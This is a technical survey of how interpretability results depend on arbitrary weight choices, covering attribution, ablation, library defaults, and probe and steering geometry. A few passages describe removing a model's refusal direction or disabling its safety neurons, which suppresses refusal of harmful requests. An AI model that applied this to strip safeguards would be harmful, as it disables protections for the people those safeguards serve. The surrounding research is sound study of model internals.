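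A set of rows or neurons that affects refusal when disabled is not necessarily the only such set, nor does it necessarily contain the decision to refuse. *Faithfulness to Refusal* reports that two attribution methods chose largely different rows, yet zeroing either set made models refuse harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) located between 48 and 130 neurons in each of ten models, and repeated searches found backups that the dominant neurons had masked. In some of the models, disabling the neurons mostly removed the stock phrases of a refusal.

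*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes checks for claims of this kind. One is to repeat the search on resampled data, where an average overlap below 0.7 between the selected sets is a concern. A similar check for scale would be to rescale the neurons at random, confirm that the outputs are unchanged, and repeat the search on the original data. The overlap between the sets selected before and after rescaling should be 1, apart from rounding errors and ties.

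## Attribution and ablation scores

An attribution divides one output of a network among the things that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. Given a function F, an input x and a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of any signal, an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, a_n), where a_i is the contribution of x_i to F(x). Researchers also attribute outputs to internal components such as neurons and attention heads, often by ablation, in which they remove a component and measure how the output changes.

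An attribution can depend on how the network computes its function, where zero is set on the scales of its inputs and logits, and what replaces a removed component. None of these choices affects the network's predictions.

### The internal form of the network

The simplest attribution is gradient times input, x_i·∂F/∂x_i. In a linear model this is the feature's coefficient times its value. The method fails where a function flattens out. For example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution to x is zero even though x is the only input and the output is 1.

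DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are designed to avoid this by passing the output's value back through the network one layer at a time. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's value with its value at the baseline and uses the ratio of the changes in place of the gradient. LRP divides each neuron's share of the output, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the neuron's value.

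Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods violate an axiom they call implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs on every input should get identical attributions. Otherwise, an explanation could depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. Here are two such networks from their paper:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

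The second network has the bias of −1 on a hidden neuron instead of the final one. If x₁ is at least 1, this makes no difference to the sum, and if x₁ is below 1, both networks return 0.

At the input (3, 1) both networks return 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both return 0. In f, the final neuron's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½. The two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the rise in the final neuron's input, so their attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the final neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The hidden neurons change by 2 and 1, and the second is subtracted, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, but the second input's negative attribution is twice as large in g as in f.

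LRP gives the same two pairs if a neuron's relevance goes only to its inputs. If the bias also receives a share, LRP gives 3 and −1 for both networks, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias. Whether LRP violates the axiom in this example depends on how it handles biases. Neither method's scores change under neuron rescaling, because it multiplies every contribution to a neuron by the same factor and so leaves the shares unchanged.

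Gradients satisfy the axiom because the derivative of F at x depends only on the values of F near x. Backpropagation works through the hidden layers to find it, but the chain rule guarantees that every route gives the same answer. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, keeps this property and also copes with flat regions. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

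IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2·½ = 1. For f and g, the output along the line is ReLU(2α − 1). The gradient is 0 on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second, so the inputs' attributions are 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

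Several methods satisfy the axiom but give different scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while a Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

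Transformers add a difficulty for LRP because they multiply activations together, such as attention weights and values. A recent variant called AttnLRP gives half of a product's relevance to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) proves that the result depends on how the product is grouped. For y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. The relevances are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). With either grouping, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, and integrated gradients from zero gives each input 8.

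You et al. also tested this on small attention networks without a softmax, trained to classify 14×14 images of handwritten digits. Without the softmax, a network can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) from its queries Q, keys K and values V and get the same output. Both versions had the same weights and about 85 percent accuracy. The table gives the correlations between the two versions' attributions, and between each version's attributions and leave-one-out scores, which measure how setting a single pixel to zero changes the output.

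| Method | Between versions | With leave-one-out, (QKᵀ)V | With leave-one-out, Q(KᵀV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Integrated gradients passes the invariance test but is a poor estimate of what happens when one removes a pixel.

The two versions differ in the order of multiplication, not in their weights, so this equivalence is broader than a function-preserving transformation. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them, and You and colleagues claim only that standard attention may have the same problem. Head transformations do not change AttnLRP's relevance scores, apart from the effect of a small constant ε that the method adds to denominators. The relevance that coordinate d of a token's vector x receives through coordinate r of the query is proportional to (x_d W_rd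 / q_r)·q_r k_r = x_d W_rd k_r, where W is the query matrix. Summing over r gives x_d(Wᵀk)_d, and the matrix Λ cancels in Wᵀk just as it does in the attention logit.

The BERT results concern accuracy rather than invariance. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. On short film reviews, its average correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

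Merging a batch normalization layer into the convolution before it preserves an image network's function but changes its LRP scores. Practitioners therefore put every image network into a standard form, with these layers merged, before applying LRP. Scores are then comparable between equivalent networks that reach the same form, although the choice of form is a convention.

### The origin of the inputs

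Let f(x) = 2x. At x = 1, gradient times input gives 2·1 = 2. If we instead record the input as u = x + 10 and correct the bias to match, the function becomes 2u − 20. The same case is now u = 11. The output and the gradient are both still 2, but gradient times input gives 2·11 = 22.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) give the general construction in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. If every input shifts by a vector m, replacing each first-layer bias b with b − w·m, where w is the neuron's incoming weights, keeps everything after that point the same. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for values from −1 to 0. The two networks made identical predictions, with 98.3 percent accuracy. Their gradient heatmaps were also identical, but their gradient-times-input heatmaps differed.

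Integrated gradients depends on the baseline. In the example, a baseline of u = 0 gives (11 − 0)·2 = 22. The old baseline x = 0 corresponds to u = 10, which gives (11 − 10)·2 = 2, as before. In the digits experiment, an all-zero baseline gave different heatmaps for the two networks. A baseline filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset gave both networks the same heatmap, because shifting the inputs shifts the lowest value by the same amount.

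Filling the baseline with the lowest pixel value fails for other shifts. Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network's biases to compensate. A baseline with the same value at every pixel then no longer corresponded to a black image, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. They could also make a hand-drawn cat appear. PatternAttribution was not affected because it derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when the same picture is added to every image.

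These failures resemble the apparent disagreements about sharpness that arise when one changes coordinates without converting the metric. If one applies the same shift to the baseline as to the input, even the checkerboard doesn't change the attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this property affine scale invariance, and it also covers changes of unit. If u = kx, the distance from the baseline is multiplied by k and the gradient is divided by k, so the attribution stays the same.

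The invariance of integrated gradients does not extend to nonlinear changes of scale. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each input ½. If we store x₁ as its square root u, then F = u²x₂. The input is still (1, 1) and the baseline is still zero, but the attributions become ⅔ for u and ⅓ for x₂. They change because a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, so the method averages gradients over different inputs.

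In language models, a change of weights can also move the origin. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Adding any vector m to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves their sum unchanged. (GPT-2 also uses the embedding table to compute its logits, but there the change adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.) Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. After this change, that baseline produces a different input to the first layer, so integrated gradients can give different attributions for the same model. The average embedding would be a safer baseline in this respect, because it shifts by m with the token embeddings.

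### The logits

The zero point of logits is also arbitrary and can differ between inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. The softmax cancels g, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, which can be any vector.

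If a two-class model has logits 2x and 0, the gradient of the first logit with respect to x is 2. Adding −2x to both logits gives 0 and −2x, and the gradient of the first becomes 0. Adding 5x instead gives 7x and 5x, and the gradient becomes 7. The difference between the logits is 2x in all three cases.

The log-probability of a class is also safe. Its gradient is

∇log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j∇f_j,

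where f_i is the logit of class i and p_i its probability. Adding ∇g to every ∇f_j changes nothing, because the probabilities add up to one. At x = 0 in the example, this gradient is 1 for all three pairs of logits.

In 2023, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration of this kind, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed. The classifier's probabilities and the heatmaps based on them did not change.

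In a language model, adding one vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it changes the scores from direct logit attribution. This popular method multiplies the vector a component writes to the residual stream by a token's row of the output matrix, holding the final normalization's divisor fixed. A component that raises every logit by 5 is credited with 5 for each token, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting the average row from every row of the matrix removes this effect. A component that adds (5, 4, 0) to the logits of three tokens then scores (2, 1, −3), and one that adds (5, 5, 5) scores zero for each.

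Log-probabilities and centred logits are both invariant, but log-probabilities subtract an average that weights tokens by their probability, while centred logits subtract one that weights all tokens equally. Their gradients differ greatly when the model is confident. In the two-class example at x = 3, the first class has a probability of about 0.998, and the gradient of its log-probability is only 0.005, while the gradient of the logit difference is still 2. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise can easily swamp such small gradients. This may be why people still use logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant pixels better when they explained logits rather than probabilities. Logit differences are invariant and their gradients don't become so small. They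 are supported by *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a library for tracing how features inside a language model produce its output.

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, their success in ordinary models needs an explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logits also encode, as a by-product of training, how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained image classifiers with a penalty that strengthens this encoding. Those classifiers' gradients identified unimportant pixels in a standard classifier better than the standard classifier's own gradients did. A clear heatmap may therefore partly reflect the images rather than the classifier's decision. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

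They also show that even an exactly invariant gradient can differ greatly between two networks that are almost equivalent. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. Comparing outputs before and after a change avoids this problem, but the outputs still need a fixed zero. The leave-one-out scores in the study by You and colleagues record the change in a single logit, so they would change if g(x) differs between the full input and the reduced one.

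### Removing a component

The most direct test of what a single attention head does is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero and measures what the model does without it. In models with value biases, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

Because a head's attention weights add up to one, averaging the values W_V x + b_V leaves the bias b_V as it was. The bias therefore adds the same vector W_O b_V to the layer's output for every input. One can set b_V to zero and add this vector to the layer's output bias b_O instead. The general formula, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* gives it for a layer with several heads, is

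b_O′ = b_O + Σ_h W_O^h b_V^h.

No output of the model changes. But zeroing the head removes the constant before the folding and leaves it in place afterwards.

Suppose a head's output along one direction is 5 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half, and the value bias contributes 4 to each. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of inputs.

| | Head's output | Change from zero ablation | Change from mean ablation |
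|---|---|---|---|
| Before folding | 5 or 3 | −5 or −3 | −1 or +1 |
| After folding | 1 or −1 | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 |

Folding subtracts 4 from both the output and its average, so the difference between them doesn't change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two other methods that are invariant for the same reason. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on a different input, and optimal ablation inserts the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

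Folding sets b_V to zero, but b_V can take any value if b_O compensates. Zero ablation can then have the same effect as replacing the head's original output with any constant the head can write, including its average output. So in a model with both kinds of bias, the function the model computes doesn't determine the effect of zeroing a head, even if we agree on which head is meant. Llama and Gemma models have no value biases, which removes this ambiguity but doesn't make zero a natural value for a head's output.

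*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends zero ablation for studies of whether a model needs certain heads. It splits a head's output into a mean and a variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups of heads. This could be a weakness of mean ablation, or the variation in those heads may have mattered little for the task. The model's architecture has value biases, so part of the mean that zero ablation removes could equally well be assigned to the layer instead of the head.

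The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some cases than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems reduced performance on those problems by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation. Arithmetic performance fell by 60.2 and 55.4 percent, respectively. The differences between the two methods are within the spread between repeated runs.

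The post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* traces a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to repeated words. The feature was found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active parts. Zeroing one head in layer 12 lowered the feature's activity by 57 percent, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7 percent. Only the first result suggests that the head drives the feature. Gemma has no value biases, so folding cannot explain the difference. The feature seems to depend on the head's average output, or else zeroing disrupts the model because it did not occur in training. This result covers one head in one layer. When a different head was removed, a second feature's activity fell by about 30 percent under both methods.

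Conclusions about whole circuits (sets of components that carry out a task) can also depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits performed slightly better on the band of inputs used to find them than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models changed direction. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), which uses zero ablation throughout, acknowledges that its main comparison between two kinds of model could reverse under another ablation method.

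The result also depends on where one inserts the zero. A head's output is separate from the others only before the output matrix W_O. Head transformations don't affect zeroing there, since Λ·0 = 0. After W_O, the heads' contributions are already added together, and a slice of the result is a group of residual-stream coordinates, which a residual-stream rotation would mix with the rest. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing before and after W_O on a copying task. The two sets of scores for individual heads had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing after W_O is an easy mistake, because attaching the ablation code to the whole attention module does exactly that.

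Running the model once per component takes a lot of computation, so people often estimate the effect of ablation from a gradient. If a neuron has activation a, replacing it with r changes the output y by about (r − a)·∂y/∂a. Setting r = 0 gives the estimate for zero ablation, −a·∂y/∂a, and setting r to the mean activation gives the estimate for mean ablation.

Neuron rescaling multiplies a and its mean by c and divides the gradient by c, so neither estimate changes. Weight times gradient is unchanged for the same reason. At x = 1, activation times gradient is 2 for the first neuron and 0.3 for the second in both the example network and its rescaled twin. In y = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(13x), which computes the same function, the scores are 1 and 1.3. Gradient times input is 2.3 in all three networks. Attribution to inputs can therefore be fully implementation invariant, but attribution to neurons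 cannot, because equivalent networks can split the same output differently among their neurons.

For a head, the sum of activation times gradient over all its coordinates is invariant under head transformations, but the individual terms are not. Folding a value bias changes even the sum, because it shifts the activation but not the gradient. Folding does not change the estimate for mean ablation.

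### How interpretability libraries load weights

TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying the inside of language models, can convert a model's weights to a standard form that is easier to analyse when it loads them. Until version 3, the library did most of this processing by default. Larson (2026) announced in April, in *TransformerLens 3.0*, that the new loader keeps the weights as published unless users request the processing.

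| Step | Old default | New default | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold normalization gains and biases into the next matrices | on | off | weight-based scores |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | on | off | lengths of residual vectors |
| Centre the output matrix | on | off | raw logits, direct logit attribution |
| Fold value biases into the output bias | on | off | zero ablation of heads |
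| Refactor each head's matrices | off | off | single coordinates of queries, keys and values |

In models that use LayerNorm, all five steps preserve the probabilities. With RMSNorm, the library has to skip centring the writing weights, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that direct logit attribution on the published weights gives "different (wrong) attributions". One can get correct attributions from these weights by applying the normalization gains and centring the logits by hand. The attributions are wrong if one skips these steps, as one could with the old loader, which did them automatically.

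The change also affects ablation scores, which can differ after an upgrade even though the model's predictions do not. Under the new default, zeroing a GPT-2 head also removes the constant contributed by its value bias, which stayed in the model under the old default. Calling the library's `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour. Scripts that use mean ablation need no correction if they recompute the means.

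## Cosines, norms and directions in hidden activations

A network's activations can also differ between equivalent sets of weights. Interpretability researchers often treat activations as vectors and measure their lengths and the angles between them. The usual measure of angle is the cosine, uᵀv/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

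Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in activation space. A linear probe is a list of weights w, fitted to labelled examples, whose dot product with an activation h predicts whether the concept is present. Adding a steering vector v to h makes the model more likely to produce French. A common choice for v is the difference in means, the average activation on French texts minus the average on other texts.

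### What a claim about activations has to survive

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses with different criteria for when two representations are the same. In their scheme, a complete claim has four parts: the transformations that count as mere changes of description, the kind of object (a vector, a line or a subspace), the procedure that computes the object, and a statement about it. When one of these transformations is applied to the activations, the procedure must return the transformed object, and the statement's truth value must not change. The difference in means, v, meets the first requirement for any invertible matrix A and shift t, because replacing every activation h with Ah + t turns v into Av.

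Researchers may choose which transformations to allow, but the architecture fixes a minimum: a claim about activations at some point in the network has to survive every function-preserving transformation that changes them. A claim that survives more transformations is stronger, but fewer quantities can support it. Their audit sorts common quantities into three groups:

| Largest set of changes survived | Quantities |
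|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | rank, span, the dimension in which two subspaces overlap, canonical correlations between two representations |
| Rotation and uniform scaling, plus a shift | cosines between directions, nearest neighbours, main directions of variance, effective rank and similar dimension counts |
| Rotation, plus a shift | lengths, distances, the size of a steering step, the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

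An analysis with several steps is usually invariant only to the transformations that every step is invariant to. For example, canonical correlation analysis gives the same result when the activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix. Its variant SVCCA does not, because it first drops the directions with low variance, and the multiplication can change which directions those are.

Shifting all activations by the same vector changes each activation but not the differences between them. In GPT-2 and other models with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of every token's embedding changes none of the model's probabilities, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. The shift can still change cosines. Suppose two residual-stream vectors are perpendicular, and each has coordinates with mean 0 and mean square 1. Adding 3 to every coordinate raises their cosine from 0 to 0.9. Subtracting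 the mean of each vector's coordinates before computing the cosine removes this effect.

### Queries and keys

The minimum is highest inside attention heads. For example, a head without rotary encoding (RoPE) might have a query (1, 2) and two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The attention scores, here simply the dot products, are 1 and 3. Multiplying the query's second coordinate by 10 and dividing that of the keys by 10 changes the query to (1, 20) and the keys to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The scores are unchanged, but the cosine between the keys rises from 0.71 to 0.995. Multiplying the keys' second coordinate by 10 and dividing the query's by 10 would instead lower the cosine to 0.10. A general head transformation can give these two keys any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

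RoPE allows only transformations that rotate each pair of coordinates and stretch it by its own factor. If the two coordinates in the example form one pair, they must stretch together, and the cosine stays at 0.71. If they belong to different pairs, the tenfold stretch is allowed and the cosine changes as before. A head of size 64 has 32 pairs with independent factors, so Yao and colleagues conclude that RoPE does not make cosines between keys invariant. The transformations that query-key normalization allows do preserve these cosines, if they are measured after the normalization and before the learned gain.

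Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a method for saving memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this store grows with the length of the text. KeyDiff deletes the tokens whose keys have the highest average cosine with the other keys in the head. Park, Jones and colleagues had noticed that keys unlike the rest tend to receive the most attention, whatever the query. On a set of long-text tasks, two Llama models lost at most 0.04 percent in accuracy with room for 8,000 tokens, and at most 1.5 percent with room for 6,000.

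Yao and colleagues do not dispute this performance but object to the explanation, which uses cosines, lengths and principal directions of keys. None of these is invariant, and neither is the choice of tokens. Suppose the example head has a third key, (1, 3), with a score of 7, and there is room for only one key. In the original head, the key least similar to the others is (1, 0), which has the lowest score, but in the stretched head it is the third key, which has the highest.

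The theory behind KeyDiff has the same weakness. Park, Jones and colleagues prove that if a query has cosine β with a new key and a negative cosine α with the average key, then the cosine between the new key and the average key is at most 1 − ½(β − α)². The inequality is true in every equivalent head, but the bound is tighter in some heads than in others. The cosine between the query and the key (1, 1) is 0.95 in the original head and 0.15 in the stretched one, although the score is 3 in both. When α and β are both near zero, the bound is near 1 and excludes almost nothing.

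As a repair, Yao and colleagues propose the distance

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries. It equals the average squared change in score from replacing one key with the other. With the single query of the example it is (3 − 1)² = 4, before and after the stretch. If the queries spread equally in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, it ranks pairs of keys as the cosine does. Yao and colleagues did not test it in a model. It also requires statistics about the queries, whereas KeyDiff needs only the keys.

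A different approach is to study the product W_QᵀW_K, which no head transformation changes, instead of queries and keys. With RoPE the corresponding products are W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, one for each distance Δ between tokens. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses them to measure how strongly a head's scores can depend on distance:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ[R(Δ) − I]W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²,

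where Δ runs through 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In the simplest case, a head has one pair of coordinates, and W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. If RoPE turns the pair by an angle θ at some distance, the term for that distance is 2(1 − cos θ). This is about 0.01 at 0.1 radians and 2 at a right angle, so a head that relies on slowly turning pairs has a low ρ.

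Bento compared ρ with the behaviour of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If the model has read "A B" earlier, it predicts B after the next A. These heads match content, so they should depend little on distance. The rank correlation between ρ and the strength of this behaviour was −0.74, −0.71, −0.55 and −0.59 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7 percent of heads with the lowest ρ in TinyLlama, and among the lowest 30 percent in Mistral 7B. Because ρ is computed from the weights alone, it can narrow the search for induction heads without running the model, but it can't identify them by itself because other heads have a low ρ too.

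Bento's second experiment is less convincing. YaRN alters RoPE so that a model can handle longer texts. Applying it to all of Mistral's heads raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. But altering any half of the heads may do less damage than altering all of them, and Bento gives no comparison with a random half. Also, moving a gain from the normalization step into W_Q and W_K changes ρ but not the model, so one should fold the gains into these matrices before computing ρ.

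### Probes, steering vectors and the refusal direction

Suppose the activations at some point in the network change from h to Ah. A steering vector must then change from v to Av, because A(h + v) = Ah + Av. A probe must change from w to A^{-T}w to keep its scores the same, since (A^{-T}w)ᵀAh = wᵀh. A program stores both vectors as lists of d numbers, and people often compare them by cosine or add a probe's weights to an activation as if they were a steering vector.

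Let the probe w and the steering vector v both be (1, 1), and let A multiply the second coordinate by 10. The steering vector becomes (1, 10) and the probe becomes (1, 0.1), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. Their dot product, which is the amount by which adding v raises the probe's score, is still 2. The dot product is a better way to compare the two because it is the same in any coordinates.

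Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works consistently for every A. The conversion requires a metric, and inside a head, where A can be almost anything, the choice of metric is arbitrary. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, function-preserving transformations only rotate the activations and scale them uniformly. For a rotation, A^{-T} = A, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way and their cosine stays the same. Scaling by c turns a steering vector v into cv but a probe w into w/c. This does not affect the cosine, but if one adds the probe's weights to the stream, their size relative to the activations is 1/c² of what it was.

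Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use one vector in two ways. At a chosen layer and token position, they subtract the mean residual-stream activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector r at that layer makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. To suppress refusal, they scale r to length 1, written r̂, and delete the component along it in every layer:

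x → x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

Yao and colleagues object that the effect of adding r depends on its length, while the effect of deleting it depends only on the line it lies on. The two experiments therefore concern different kinds of object, and the conclusion that there is a single refusal direction is stronger than either supports. Deletion also uses r̂ both as a probe, to measure the amount r̂ᵀx, and as a steering vector, to subtract it, so its result would change under a change of coordinates by a general matrix A.

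Both intervention experiments, however, would give the same refusals in any equivalent model produced by rotating or uniformly scaling the residual stream. The 13 models come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families, which use RMSNorm. Rotation turns r together with the activations of every layer, and uniform scaling multiplies r and the activations by the same factor.

The direction may not be unique, because different vectors can have the same effect even when the weights are fixed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts directions from 11 kinds of refusal and finds that steering with geometrically distinct directions produces similar refusal rates and mainly changes how the models phrase their refusals. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even perpendicular changes to a steering vector can leave its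 effect on behaviour the same. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they have different effects, even where the cosine is invariant.

### The scale of the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream preserves both lengths and cosines, but scaling it uniformly preserves only the cosines. An activation length of 50 therefore means nothing by itself. The ratio of lengths between two layers is informative, because both lengths scale by the same factor.

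The same applies to the coefficient that multiplies a steering vector. If activations have length 50, a steering vector of length 1 with a coefficient of 5 moves them by a tenth of their length. In a copy of the model with a doubled stream, the same vector and coefficient move them by a twentieth, so the same effect requires a coefficient of 10. If the vector is an unnormalized difference in means, it doubles along with the stream and the old coefficient still works.

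Published steering methods scale their vectors differently. Yao and colleagues point out that Activation Addition leaves its vectors unnormalized. Contrastive Activation Addition gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length but does not adjust for layers, although activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. The same coefficient can therefore mean steps of different sizes. Stating the step as a fraction of the typical activation length would make coefficients in the residual stream comparable. Inference-Time Intervention instead uses standard deviations of the activations along the steering direction. However, it steers the outputs of attention heads, where a head transformation can stretch some directions more than others, and a single standard deviation does not correct for that.

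### Choosing a metric

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured how much cosines can change while predictions stay the same. Cain multiplied the last hidden activations of two small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and applied the inverse in the output layer. The cosine between two inputs' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a classifier of handwritten digits and 0.05 in one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In both networks, one or two of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed on average.

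The distortion depends on how unevenly the matrix stretches space. A rotation did not change the cosines, but when the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37 percent of CIFAR-10 inputs had a different nearest neighbour. The larger distortions are realistic for queries, keys and values, but not for the residual stream or ordinary ReLU neurons, which allow fewer transformations. Cain's networks needed an extra matrix after the ReLU to make these distortions possible.

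Cain suggests whitening the activations before measuring angles, by multiplying them by Σ^{-1/2}, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The dot product of two vectors then becomes uᵀΣ^{-1}v. This is invariant under any invertible linear map A, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the factors cancel. However, whitening gives every direction equal variance, including directions that contain mostly noise. In the digits network the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one. The result also depends on the inputs used to estimate Σ.

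Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose a metric by its meaning instead. A language model computes the logit of a word as λᵀγ, where λ is the final activation and γ is the word's row of the output matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and λ with A^{-T}λ leaves all the logits the same. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the angles between word vectors.

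They therefore add a requirement. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The directions of such concepts should be perpendicular. They also assume that the two concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Under these conditions one suitable choice is the causal inner product

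⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)^{-1} v,

in which Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. The requirement leaves d numbers undetermined in a space of d dimensions, and Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

Suppose the four words have the vectors king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0), the language direction is (1, 1), and their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The inverse covariance matrix is 4 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the two directions are perpendicular under the inner product it defines. Multiplying the gender direction by this matrix gives a steering vector proportional to (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to λ raises the logit of "queen" by 1 relative to "king" and leaves the logit of "roi" unchanged relative to "king". Adding the gender direction (1, 0) would raise "queen" and "roi" equally.

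Tests on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 matched the predictions. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of related concepts. Steering towards the female form after "Long live the" changed the most likely word from "king" to "queen" without favouring "King" over "king". But the steering test adds little independent evidence. It changes the last vector before the logits, so its effect on a pair of words necessarily equals the causal inner product between the concept and that pair.

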